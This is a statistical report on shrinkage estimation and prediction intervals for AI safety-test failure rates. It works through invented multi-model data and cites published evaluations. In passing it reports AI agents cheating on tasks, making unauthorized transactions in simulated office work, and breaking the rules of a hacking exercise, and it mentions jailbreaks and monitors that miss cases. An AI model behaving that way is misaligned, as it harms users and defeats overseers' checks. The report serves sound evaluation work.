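# Shrinkage estimates of AI safety failure rates and the width of their prediction intervals

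## Safety failure rates and the noise in them

Shrinkage estimation is a method for estimating several similar quantities when there is little data on each. The statistician first estimates each quantity separately, then moves each estimate part of the way toward the average of them all, moving noisier estimates further. Statisticians have long used the method for batting averages and the incomes of small districts.

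To measure how often AI models fail safety tests, an evaluator (a developer, a government institute or an outside firm) gives several models dangerous or tempting requests and counts how often each one behaves unsafely. With a few hundred requests per model, the counts are noisy, and shrinkage makes the estimated rates more accurate on average. But how far to shrink depends on variances that the evaluator has to estimate from the same handful of models, and the usual interval around a shrunken rate treats those estimates as exact. So an interval meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it less often.

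### What a safety suite records

A safety suite is a set of tests that an evaluator scores together. In the simplest kind, each test is one prompt, such as a request for help with a weapon, and a grader (often another language model) marks the answer safe or unsafe. The main suite in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, works this way, with harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Other suites score a whole conversation as one pass or fail. Anthropic's suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, or only 160 results per model. Suites for agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, score each run. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

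The failure rate is the share of test prompts or runs on which a model behaves unsafely. Developers often report the rate of safe behavior instead. For example, Anthropic's "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 is equivalent to a failure rate of 5.33%.

Behind the observed rate stands a true rate, the one that an unlimited number of similar tests would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this in terms of a "super-population": the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen stock of questions, and the evaluator wants the average over the whole stock. (Someone who cares only about the fixed list of prompts in the suite has a different target and needs a different error bar, a distinction that the US standards agency sets out in NIST's *New Report*.)

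A failure rate can be wrong for reasons other than sampling noise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model as a monitor to flag runs in which the models under test broke the rules of a hacking exercise. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents the rates as lower bounds. More runs would reduce the noise in those rates but would not correct for the missed cases.

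### The sampling variance

Suppose a model has a true failure rate p. Score each test X = 1 if the model fails and X = 0 if it does not. The average of X is p. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average of X² is p as well, and the variance of one score, which is the average of the square minus the square of the average, comes to p − p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of failures in n tests has variance np(1 − p). The observed rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². Hence:

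sampling variance = p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of the observed rate's variance, and it is roughly how far the observed rate can be expected to fall from the true rate, p. Since p is unknown, the evaluator uses the observed rate in its place when calculating the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which the distribution of an average approaches as the sample size n grows (the central limit theorem).

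At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 tests, 2.1 with 200 and 0.67 with 2,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tests. Estimates for subgroups are noisier because each subgroup has fewer tests. If 200 prompts are spread evenly over 16 policy areas, each area gets 12 or 13, and the standard error at a true rate of 10% is about 8.5 points.

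The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which seven translations of one prompt are not. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error.

### Error bars in published safety reports

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) observed in *HiBayES* that most evaluation reports give single figures with no measure of uncertainty. The big developers' 2026 reports are inconsistent about including one.

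Anthropic prints a plus-or-minus figure beside most rates. In the September card, Fable 5.1 scores 94.67% (± 0.73%) on single-turn harmful prompts and Claude Opus 5 scores 96.34% (± 0.16%). Anthropic does not state in the caption whether the figure is one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. The table also omits the number of prompts, which Miller, himself at Anthropic, had recommended printing. Shrinkage uses the sampling variance, which is the square of the standard error, so a reader who mistakes a 95% half-width for a standard error gets a variance nearly four times too large.

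Error bars are much wider on narrower suites. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives the share of long conversations about suicide and self-harm that each of five models handled appropriately. Opus 5 scored highest, at 69% (± 9%), and Claude Mythos 5 lowest, at 54% (± 14%), but all five intervals overlap one another. Under a table of bias scores in the same card, Anthropic notes that the bold type for the best model ignores the margin of error.

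OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals), but not for the rates at which four models caused harm in simulated office work. The missing intervals hardly matter for some harms, such as unauthorized transactions, which GPT-5.6 Sol made in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. That gap would be about four standard errors even if each model had faced only fifty tests. But the four rates for service disruption are 0.6%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.0%, and readers can't tell whether the models' underlying rates differ without knowing the number of tests.

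These rates are all direct estimates, meaning that the developer divides a model's failures or successes by the number of tests run on that model, without using data from the other models in the table.

### Ten models, 200 prompts each

The calculations in the rest of this report use an invented data set. Ten fictional models each answer the same suite's 200 prompts, and the number of failures per model ranges from 10 to 31.

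| Model | Failures in 200 | Direct estimate | Direct 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.8% to 9.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 6.0% | 1.8% to 10.2% |
| 3 | 14 | 7.0% | 2.8% to 11.2% |
| 4 | 17 | 8.5% | 4.3% to 12.7% |
| 5 | 19 | 9.5% | 5.3% to 13.7% |
| 6 | 21 | 10.5% | 6.3% to 14.7% |
| 7 | 23 | 11.5% | 7.3% to 15.7% |
| 8 | 25 | 12.5% | 8.3% to 16.7% |
| 9 | 28 | 14.0% | 9.8% to 18.2% |
| 10 | 31 | 15.5% | 11.3% to 19.7% |

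The mean rate is 10%. With p = 0.10 and n = 200, the formula gives a sampling variance of 0.00045, or D = 4.5 in squared percentage points. The standard error is √4.5 = 2.12 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 4.16, so the direct interval for the worst model is 15.5 ± 4.16 points.

Using one D for all ten models is a simplification. Model 10's own rate would give it a variance of 6.5 and an interval of ± 5.0, while Model 1's would give it 2.4. The common value keeps the algebra clean, and at these rates the damage is tolerable. (When failures are rare it isn't, and a model with no failures at all gets a variance of zero.)

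Suppose a company has a rule against deploying any model that fails more than 15% of the time. Model 10 breaks the rule by one failure, since 30 out of 200 would have been exactly 15%. Luettgau and colleagues worry about cases like this, where a score falls just to one side of a threshold and a percentage alone doesn't help the decision-maker. The interval does help, at least by showing that the data fit a true rate of 12% about as well as one of 19%.

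### Coverage

How far to trust an interval depends on its coverage, which is how often intervals built by the same method contain the true value. The intended figure, here 95%, is the nominal coverage. The true value is unknown in real data, so statisticians check coverage by simulation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial test results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual interval, with nominal coverage of 95%, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests and less often on smaller ones.

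That shortfall is modest, but a larger one appears when the evaluator picks out the worst model after seeing the results, as evaluators commonly do. If all ten models had the same true rate of 10%, with a standard error of 2.12 percentage points, the highest of the ten observed rates would still average about 13.3% by chance. The interval around that highest rate contains the true 10% only if none of the ten observed rates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each model has a 97.5% chance of meeting that condition, so the chance that all ten meet it is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. The direct interval's coverage is therefore close to the stated 95% for a model chosen in advance, but well below it for the model with the highest observed failure rate.

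### Separate rates, one rate, or something between

The direct estimates are one extreme, which statisticians call no pooling. Each model's failure rate is estimated only from its own 200 prompts, so results from other models can't bias it. But each estimate has the full noise of that small sample, and the highest and lowest estimates in the table are probably too extreme.

Complete pooling takes the opposite approach. The evaluator combines all the results, 200 failures in 2,000 prompts, and reports 10% for every model. If the models shared one rate, this would be an excellent estimate, with a standard error of 0.67 points and an interval of 10 ± 1.3. But their rates almost certainly differ. Noise alone would give the ten observed rates a variance of about 4.5. The actual variance is 11.9, and chance would produce a spread that large fewer than one time in 200. Reporting one rate for every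 model also defeats the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether some models are worse than others.

Partial pooling moves each direct estimate partway toward the pooled mean. The distance depends on how noisy the estimate is compared with how much the models truly differ (the next section has the formula). An eleventh model that failed 3 of 20 prompts would have an observed rate of 15%, close to Model 10's, but a standard error over three times as large. Its rate would be less reliable, so partial pooling would pull it much further toward 10%. This adds a little bias but reduces noise by more. It improves the estimates over the whole set of models, though it can worsen the estimate for a model that really is unusual.

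### Random effects and two kinds of interval

To say how much the models truly differ, statisticians write each observed rate y_i as a sum:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the mean true rate in the population of models, u_i is the difference between model i's true rate and μ, and e_i is the sampling error from the choice of prompts, with variance D. The analyst treats u_i as a random effect, meaning a draw from a population with mean zero and variance A. This between-group variance is a variance component, the variance of one kind of random effect, and must be estimated from the data. The observed rates vary because of both u_i and e_i, so their variance is A + D.

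The assumption is that, before seeing the results, the evaluator had no particular reason to place one model above the mean and another below it. The models need not have been drawn at random. The assumption is reasonable for ten general-purpose chatbots of the same generation, but much less so if only nine of them went through safety training.

An interval for a true rate changes meaning once the rate is treated as a random draw. The direct interval for Model 10 is a confidence interval, which treats the model's true rate as a fixed number and doesn't depend on the other nine models. The 95% means that if Model 10 were tested many times, each time on a fresh set of 200 prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain its true rate.

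An interval around a partially pooled rate is called a prediction interval because its target, μ + u_i, is itself random. Statisticians "predict" random quantities and "estimate" fixed ones, so the term doesn't imply a forecast, and Model 10's true rate already exists. Each imagined repetition now draws a new true rate from the population and then tests a model with that rate. Coverage of 95% is therefore an average over the models that the population might produce, and coverage can be much poorer for the few that lie far from the mean. The interval can, however, be narrower than ± 4.16, since it draws on 2,000 prompts instead of 200. How much narrower depends on the variance A, which is hard to estimate precisely from ten models.

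## How an estimated rate is pulled toward the pooled mean

To decide how far to move each rate, statisticians usually add one assumption to the sum y_i = μ + u_i + e_i, namely that both random terms follow normal curves. Write θ_i for model i's true rate, μ + u_i. The assumption then has two levels:

y_i, given θ_i, is normal with mean θ_i and variance D_i

θ_i is normal with mean μ and variance A

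The upper line describes the noise of the test, and the lower line describes the spread of true rates among models. This is the simplest case of the Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used in 1979 to estimate incomes in American towns of fewer than 1,000 people. *A Second-Order Efficient Empirical Bayes Confidence Interval* (Yoshimori and Lahiri, 2014) sets out the standard version, in which the analyst takes every D_i as known. For failure rates, D_i is never known exactly, because p(1 − p)/n contains the unknown p, but the ten-model example keeps D at 4.5 throughout.

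### The best weight

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator also knows μ and A. She considers estimates of the form μ + w(y_i − μ), where w is the share of the observed deviation that she keeps. Keeping all of it (w = 1) gives the direct estimate, and keeping none (w = 0) gives every model the pooled mean. Since y_i − μ = u_i + e_i, the error of her estimate is

w(u_i + e_i) − u_i = w·e_i − (1 − w)·u_i

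The two terms are independent and average zero, so when she squares the error and averages, the cross-product drops out:

MSE = w²D_i + (1 − w)²A

The D_i part is test noise that gets into the estimate, and the A part is the cost of ignoring real differences between models. Raising w increases one and reduces the other. The derivative with respect to w is 2wD_i − 2(1 − w)A, which is zero at w = A/(A + D_i). The share she discards is the shrinkage factor,

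B_i = D_i/(A + D_i)

and the estimate is

(1 − B_i)y_i + B_i μ

This is the best linear unbiased predictor (BLUP). Substituting the best w into the mean squared error (MSE) gives (1 − B_i)D_i. The direct estimate has an MSE of D_i, so B_i is also the fraction by which shrinkage reduces the MSE.

That derivation used only means and variances, so it doesn't require normality. If the distributions are normal, the BLUP is also the mean of θ_i given the observed rate (the posterior mean, in Bayesian terms), so no other formula, linear or not, has a smaller MSE.

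In practice the evaluator doesn't know μ, so she replaces it with a weighted average of the observed rates, giving each the weight 1/(A + D_i). When the D_i are equal, this is the plain average. The resulting estimate is still the best linear unbiased predictor (BLUP), meaning that no other linear unbiased predictor has a smaller mean squared error. *That BLUP Is a Good Thing* (Robinson, 1991) reproduces the argument. Any other linear unbiased predictor equals the BLUP plus a linear combination of the data whose expected value is zero. That combination is uncorrelated with the BLUP's error, so adding it can only increase the error variance.

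### Estimating the between-group variance

The observed rates have variance A + D, and the evaluator knows D. The method of moments subtracts one from the other. For equal sampling variances and an observed average ȳ, the formula is

estimated A = Σ(y_i − ȳ)²/(m − 1) − D, or zero if that is negative

A negative result means the observed rates vary less than they would from test noise alone. The estimate is then set to zero, so B is 1 and every model gets the pooled mean.

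Maximum likelihood takes another route and picks the value of A under which the observed rates are most probable. In its ordinary form it comes out too low on average, because the rates lie closer to their own average than to the true μ. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) avoids this by using only the differences among the rates, which don't depend on μ. With S for the sum of squares Σ(y_i − ȳ)², the function to maximize in the equal-variance case is

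(A + D)^(−(m−1)/2) × exp(−S/(2(A + D)))

It peaks at A + D = S/(m − 1), the same answer as the method of moments. (Ordinary maximum likelihood has m in place of m − 1.)

The methods give different estimates of A when the D_i differ. REML then needs a numerical search and gives well-measured groups more influence. Fay and Herriot's method adjusts A until Σ(y_i − μ̂)²/(A + D_i) equals m − 1, where μ̂ is the weighted average for that value of A. The R package *sae* (Molina and Marhuenda, 2015) offers both methods and ordinary maximum likelihood.

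Whichever method she chooses, the evaluator puts the estimated A into the BLUP formula as if it were the true value, which gives the empirical BLUP, or EBLUP. In the normal model, this equals the empirical Bayes estimate, named for estimating the prior distribution from the data. Using an estimated A makes the estimate modestly less accurate, but it does more harm to the usual interval, which leaves out the error in A.

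### The ten models after shrinkage

For the ten invented models, the squared deviations from 10% add up to 107.5. Dividing by 9 gives the observed variance, 11.94. Subtracting the sampling variance of 4.5 leaves an estimated A of 7.44, so the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The shrinkage factor is 4.5/11.94 = 0.377. Each model's estimated rate is therefore 62.3% as far from the mean as its observed rate, and Model 10 moves from 15.5% to 10 + 0.623 × 5.5 = 13.4%.

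| Model | Direct estimate | Shrunken estimate (EBLUP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 7 | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 9 | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 13.4% |

If 7.44 were the true A and 10% the true mean, the MSE would fall from 4.5 to 2.8. To get the same improvement from more testing, the evaluator would need about 320 prompts per model instead of 200.

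Model 10's estimated rate is now 13.4%, below the company's 15% limit, though the model has answered no extra prompts. This shouldn't be much reassurance, since 15% is still well within the range of plausible true rates. But if the two-level model is right, 13.4% is a better guess than the observed rate, even though the evaluator picked Model 10 because it had the worst score. The formula gives the average true rate among models with that observed rate, and picking the model with the highest observed rate afterwards doesn't change that average.

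Robinson points out that "unbiased" in BLUP means only that the estimates and the true values have the same average over the whole population. For a model whose true rate is 15%, direct estimates from repeated tests would average 15%, but shrunken ones would average 13.1%, so shrinkage understates the failure rates of models that really are bad. However, models *observed* at 15% have true rates averaging 13.1%. The two statements are compatible because the first fixes the true rate and the second fixes the observed rate. The evaluator sees only the observed rate, which is the argument for shrinking.

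How far Model 10 should move depends on the estimation method, so it is less certain than the table suggests. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates A as 6.25, which moves the model to 13.2%. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) uses a version for equal variances that estimates B directly as (m − 3)D/S. Here that gives 0.293, which moves Model 10 to 13.9%. The paper uses m − 3 because an unbiased estimate of A + D doesn't give an unbiased estimate of B, which has A + D in its denominator. With ten groups, and ignoring the cap at 1, the moment method overstates B by a factor of 9/7 on average. With a hundred groups the factor would be 99/97, which is negligible.

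### Unequal test counts

Shrinkage can change the ranking of models when they are tested on different numbers of prompts, but not when the numbers are equal. As an example, suppose three more models each have an observed failure rate of 15%. The mean stays at 10% and A at 7.44, and the sampling variances again use the common rate of 10%.

| Prompts | Sampling variance D_i | Shrinkage factor B_i | Shrunken estimate |
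|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 0.858 | 10.7% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 0.377 | 13.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.057 | 14.7% |

After shrinkage, the model tested on 20 prompts ranks as safer than Model 7, which failed only 11.5% of the time. This is reasonable as a best guess, but it gives developers of bad models an incentive to have them tested very little, since they can then get a nearly average estimate.

Efron and Morris show how large such reversals can be in real data. They estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, measuring each as the excess over the number of cases expected for the city's age mix. The shrinkage factors ranged from 0.10 to 0.88. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above expectation, also had the noisiest estimate. Shrinkage reduced its excess to 3.5% and moved it to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest rate was measured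 far more precisely, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19%, and it moved into first place.

### Shrinking toward a regression

A common mean is a crude target if the evaluator knows something relevant about each model before testing it. The full Fay–Herriot model replaces μ with a regression prediction, x_i′β, where x_i contains the known facts about group i (the covariates) and β contains their estimated coefficients. The formula for B_i stays the same, but A now measures only the variation that the regression does not explain.

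Suppose Models 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10 are small and the other five are large. The small models average 11.9% and the large ones 8.1%. Using separate means reduces the sum of squared deviations from 107.5 to 71.4. Dividing by 8 (ten models less two estimated means) and subtracting 4.5 gives an A of 4.4, and B rises to 0.504. Each estimate now moves about half of the way to its group's mean, up from 38% of the way to the common mean, but the group means are closer to the observed rates on average. Model 10 goes to 13.7%, slightly higher than with the common mean. Model 3, with an observed rate of 7.0%, rises to 9.5% rather than the 8.1% given by the common mean.

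If those variances were exact, the MSE would be 2.2 instead of 2.8. The developer of Model 3 might still object that the evaluator has marked its model down for being small. The adjustment improves estimates on average across small models, but it can penalize a small model that really is safer than its peers. An evaluator who chooses the covariates after seeing the results could also abuse that choice.

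### Cows, batting averages and small towns

The formula predates language models. Charles Henderson published the equations for best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) in 1950 for animal breeding, where the random effects are bulls' genetic merits and the data are their daughters' milk yields. In Robinson's small example, the daughters of three bulls each give 10 units more than a fourth bull's daughters in the same herd. Least squares rates the three bulls equally, but BLUP rates the bull with two recorded daughters at 0.76 above average and the bulls with one each at 0.52 and 0.40.

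Willard James and Charles Stein reached a similar estimator in 1961 without assuming that the true values come from a population. Their estimator shrinks the observed values toward a fixed guess. For three or more normal means with equal, known variances, it has a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true means are. Shrinking toward the observed average instead requires at least four means. The guarantee covers only the total error, and the expected error for one unusual mean can get much worse.

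Efron and Morris explained the James–Stein rule as an empirical Bayes estimate and tried it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of 1970 to predict the rest of his season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 71% and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18.

Fay and Herriot added the regression and the unequal variances, and the US Census Bureau adopted their income estimates. Government statisticians have relied on the approach since, in a field called small area estimation, and have sometimes been able to check it. *Measuring uncertainty associated with model-based small area estimators* describes one check, in which Beaumont and Bocci compared shrunken and direct estimates of local unemployment from Canada's Labour Force Survey with results from a much larger household survey. The shrunken estimates had far smaller relative errors.

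### Trials on language models

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic trial on language models. The aim was to estimate a model's accuracy on each topic within a larger test. Four small models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from a dozen data sets. Each group was one model on one topic, so each data set had from 40 to more than 200 groups. The researchers drew a sample with as few as ten questions for some of the smaller topics, computed the estimates, and compared them with the accuracy on the full data set. They repeated this 1,000 times.

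Their target was a flexible machine-learned regression, with features such as the model's identity and its stated confidence. Such a regression can fit noise, which would make its residuals too small and the estimate of A too low. So they fitted it on half of the data, estimated A on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

The mean squared error (MSE) of the shrunken estimates was on average about 30% below that of the direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone. In the median data set, shrinkage improved on direct estimation by 19% when every group had ten questions and by 14% when every group had 50. With 50 questions, the regression alone had an error 52% higher than the direct estimate's. Shrinkage did worse than direct estimation in one case, the text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of mixed tests. Most groups there had plenty of questions, and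 the MSE was 0.0016 with shrinkage and 0.0010 with direct estimation.

The intervals around the shrunken rates were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. Their coverage was mostly at or above 90%, while the direct intervals reached the nominal 95%, so some of the narrowing came from lower coverage. This was also a favorable version of the interval, designed to tolerate true rates that aren't normally distributed, and its guarantee applies only to average coverage. An evaluator with ten models will probably have more difficulty than Fogliato and colleagues did, since even their smallest data set had four times as many groups from which to estimate A.

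Later work has mostly improved the estimates being shrunk and the values they are shrunk toward. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses a predictor's guesses on ungraded items to make each group's direct estimate more precise, then shrinks that estimate by an amount that depends on its remaining variance. At AISI, Luettgau and colleagues model pass-or-fail results with a binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation, and recommend partial pooling even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their software works on logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

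Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, applied the Fay–Herriot model. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 sampled questions per type, then checked the estimates against its accuracy on all 9,324 questions. Shrinking toward a common mean barely improved on the direct estimates, whose typical error was 8.2 percentage points. Adding each task type's historical difficulty (the share of earlier models' answers that were correct) as a covariate reduced the error to 6.7 points. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the difficulty of individual questions to correct the direct estimates and shared information between related task types. Interval coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

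The formula may explain why the common mean had so little effect. If some kinds of task are far harder for a model than others, A is large compared with D, B is close to zero, and the estimates hardly move. Ten chatbots on one safety suite may well be more alike than 34 kinds of task, as the ten chatbots in the invented example are. But an evaluator who wants failure rates by hazard category should probably look for a good covariate before expecting much from pooling.

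In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) avoid shrinkage, partly because it often depends on assumptions about the distribution of true scores. They draw repeated subsets of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again on each subset, and measure how much the top scorer's result exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They rescale this excess for the size of the subsets and subtract it from the published top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, this lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the reduction ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The correction applies to a place in the ranking, so unlike the EBLUP, it doesn't give each model an estimate that reflects how much data that model has.

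One clear advantage of resampling whole tasks is that it preserves any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. The two-level model treats the sampling errors e_i as independent, but all ten invented models answered the same 200 prompts. If those prompts happened to be unusually tempting, all ten observed rates would be too high.

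## Tasks and benchmarks as random effects

With a single suite, the evaluator can't tell whether the prompts are unusually likely to cause failures or the current generation of models is unusually prone to them, because both effects end up in μ. If she runs the same models on several suites, she can separate the two effects and estimate how a model would do on a suite nobody has run yet.

### Four sources of variation

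Arrange the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each suite. The observed rate of model i on suite j is then

y_ij = μ + u_i + s_j + g_ij + e_ij

The mean μ is now an average over models and suites. The model effect u_i, with variance A, is how far model i's average over all suites lies from μ. The suite effect s_j, with variance C, is how much suite j raises or lowers the failure rate of every model alike. The interaction g_ij, with variance G, is whatever the two effects leave unexplained in the true rate, as when a generally safe model is weak against prompts in Swahili. The last term is the sampling noise, with variance D_ij. (If the prompts in a suite happen to be more tempting than the stock they came from, the whole column rises, and the analysis counts the rise as part of s_j.)

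With only one column, u_i and g_ij always appear as a sum. So the between-group variance of 7.44 in the ten-model example is A + G, and Model 10's shrunken rate of 13.4% is an estimate for that suite only. An estimate of its failure rate on other suites depends on how the 7.44 divides between A and G, which can't be determined from one suite's data.

A small invented table shows how several suites can. Three models each answer 2,000 prompts in each of four suites, with these failure rates in percent:

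| Model | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Suite 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| R | 5 | 11 | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 |

The residuals left after fitting the row and column effects give an estimate of G + D. For example, Model P averages 3 points below the overall mean and Suite 1 averages 6 below, so the two effects alone predict 1% for P on Suite 1. The observed rate is 2%, so the residual is 1. The twelve squared residuals add up to 16, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives 2.67 as the estimate of G + D. The variance of the three row means is 9, which estimates A + (G + D)/4 because each row mean averages four cells, so A is about 8.3. The variance of the column means is 26.7, which estimates C + (G + D)/3, so C is about 25.8. D is about 0.45 by the binomial formula, which leaves 2.2 for G.

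When every model has taken every suite, this subtraction gives the same estimates as REML unless an estimate comes out negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) relies on the same equivalence for a study in which seven companies' language models scored the same material. That study's residual combines the interaction with the noise, but a safety evaluator can separate them because she can calculate D from the number of prompts.

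### Crossed and nested designs

Models and suites are *crossed* in that table, since every model is tested on every suite. Prompts are *nested* in suites, since each prompt belongs to only one. Nesting can have several levels. One of the statistical models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) groups the items of HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, into seven harm domains, so prompts are nested in domains and domains in the suite.

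Crossing models with suites makes comparisons much more precise. Models P and R differ by 6 points on average. Because both were tested on the same four suites, the suite effects cancel, and the difference has variance 2(G + D)/4 = 1.33. Its standard error is 1.2 points, so the gap is five standard errors. If R had been tested on four other suites, the suite effects would stay in the difference and its variance would be 2(C + G + D)/4 = 14.2. The standard error would then be 3.8 points, and the same gap would be 1.6 standard errors. Readers face this second situation when each developer runs its own suites on its own models, and a low failure rate may mean a safe model or an easy suite.

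Suite effects can be large. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a crossed random-effects model to the scores of more than 4,000 language models on six capability benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The benchmark's main effect accounted for 43% of the variance. A model's contributor (roughly, who submitted it) accounted for 9%, its architecture for 4% and its type of tuning for 2%. The benchmark's interactions with these three factors each accounted for 3% to 5%. If an evaluator compared two models' scores on different benchmarks from that leaderboard, the difference would mostly reflect the benchmarks. These benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge, and the shares for safety suites may differ.

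### Three rates for one model

"This model's failure rate" can mean its rate on a suite it has been tested on, its average rate over a population of suites, or its rate on a suite it hasn't been tested on. Each needs its own interval. The formulas below use the model's own results on J suites and treat the variances as known, with the same D for every suite.

| Target | True value | Prediction variance |
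|---|---|---|
| Rate on suite j, already run | μ + u_i + s_j + g_ij | D for the direct estimate |
| Mean over the population of suites | μ + u_i | (C + G + D)/J |
| Rate on a suite not yet run | μ + u_i + s_new + g_i,new | C + G + (C + G + D)/J |

For a suite already run, the only error is sampling noise, which can be brought as close to zero as needed by adding prompts. Shrinking the estimate toward the model's mean over suites lowers the variance further, to (C + G)D/(C + G + D) if that mean is known.

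To estimate the population mean, the evaluator averages the observed rates from J suites. Her average includes suite effects and interactions, which average to zero over the whole population of suites but not over the few she ran. Running more suites reduces the resulting error, but adding prompts to the same suites doesn't.

The rate on a new suite includes all of the error in that mean, plus a suite effect and an interaction that she has never observed. Their variance, C + G, remains even after a thousand suites. (If other models have already taken the new suite, their results reveal most of s_new, and the part that remains is close to G.)

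Suppose one model fails 4%, 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 20% of the prompts in six suites of 2,000 prompts each. The mean is 11%. The squared deviations sum to 176, and dividing by 5 gives a variance of 35.2 and a standard deviation of 5.93 points. One row of the table isn't enough to separate C from G, but these intervals depend only on their sum. Sampling noise contributes about 0.5 of the 35.2, and the calculations below ignore it.

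On the suite where the model failed 20% of the time, the interval is ± 1.8 points. Shrinkage would move that rate only to 19.9%, because the suites differ much more than noise alone would explain. For the mean over the population of suites, the standard error is 5.93/√6 = 2.42. The standard deviation is estimated from six values, so the multiplier should be 2.57, from the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for an estimated standard deviation. The interval for the mean is then 11 ± 6.2.

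### The interval for a seventh suite

The plug-in interval for a seventh suite treats 11 and 5.93 as the true population mean and standard deviation, so its half-width is 1.96 × 5.93 = 11.6 points.

That leaves out the errors in the mean and the standard deviation. Including the error in the mean raises the variance from 35.2 to 35.2 × (1 + 1/6) = 41.1, and the standard deviation from 5.93 to 6.41. Allowing for the error in the standard deviation means using the multiplier 2.57 again, so the corrected half-width is 2.57 × 6.41 = 16.5 points. If the suites are independent draws from a normal population, and large enough for sampling noise to be negligible, this interval has exactly 95% coverage.

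The same reasoning gives the plug-in interval's coverage. Dividing the difference between the new suite's rate and the observed mean by √(7/6) times the observed standard deviation gives a ratio that follows the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom over repeated samples. The plug-in interval contains the new rate when this ratio is below 1.96/√(7/6) = 1.81 in absolute value, which happens about 87% of the time. Coverage would be 77% with three suites and 93% with twenty.

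Both intervals run below zero, the plug-in from −0.6% to 22.6% and the t interval from −5.5% to 27.5%. Cutting them off at zero would remove the impossible values but keep the bad assumption that rates this close to zero spread out symmetrically. A scale without a floor, such as the logarithm of the odds, suits these rates better. The upper end matters more to the company with the 15% limit. By the same t calculation, this model's rate on a seventh suite has about a 28% chance of exceeding 15%, although the model's average rate is 11%.

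Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine clinical trials in a random-effects meta-analysis. Trials take the place of suites, and a treatment's effect takes the place of the failure rate. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, complained that analysts usually reported only the average effect and its confidence interval. To show the danger, they built an artificial set of 80 wildly inconsistent studies whose mean and standard error matched those of eight real trials that agreed closely. They proposed adding an interval for the true effect in a new study:

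mean ± t × √(estimated between-study variance + squared standard error of the mean)

For k studies, they used a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would widen the six-suite interval to ± 17.8. They called this a compromise. An ordinary sample of k observations would have k − 1, but a meta-analyst has only a noisy estimate of each study's true effect. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this use of the t distribution ad hoc. With suites of 2,000 prompts, the observed rates are close to the true ones, so k − 1 is the better choice.

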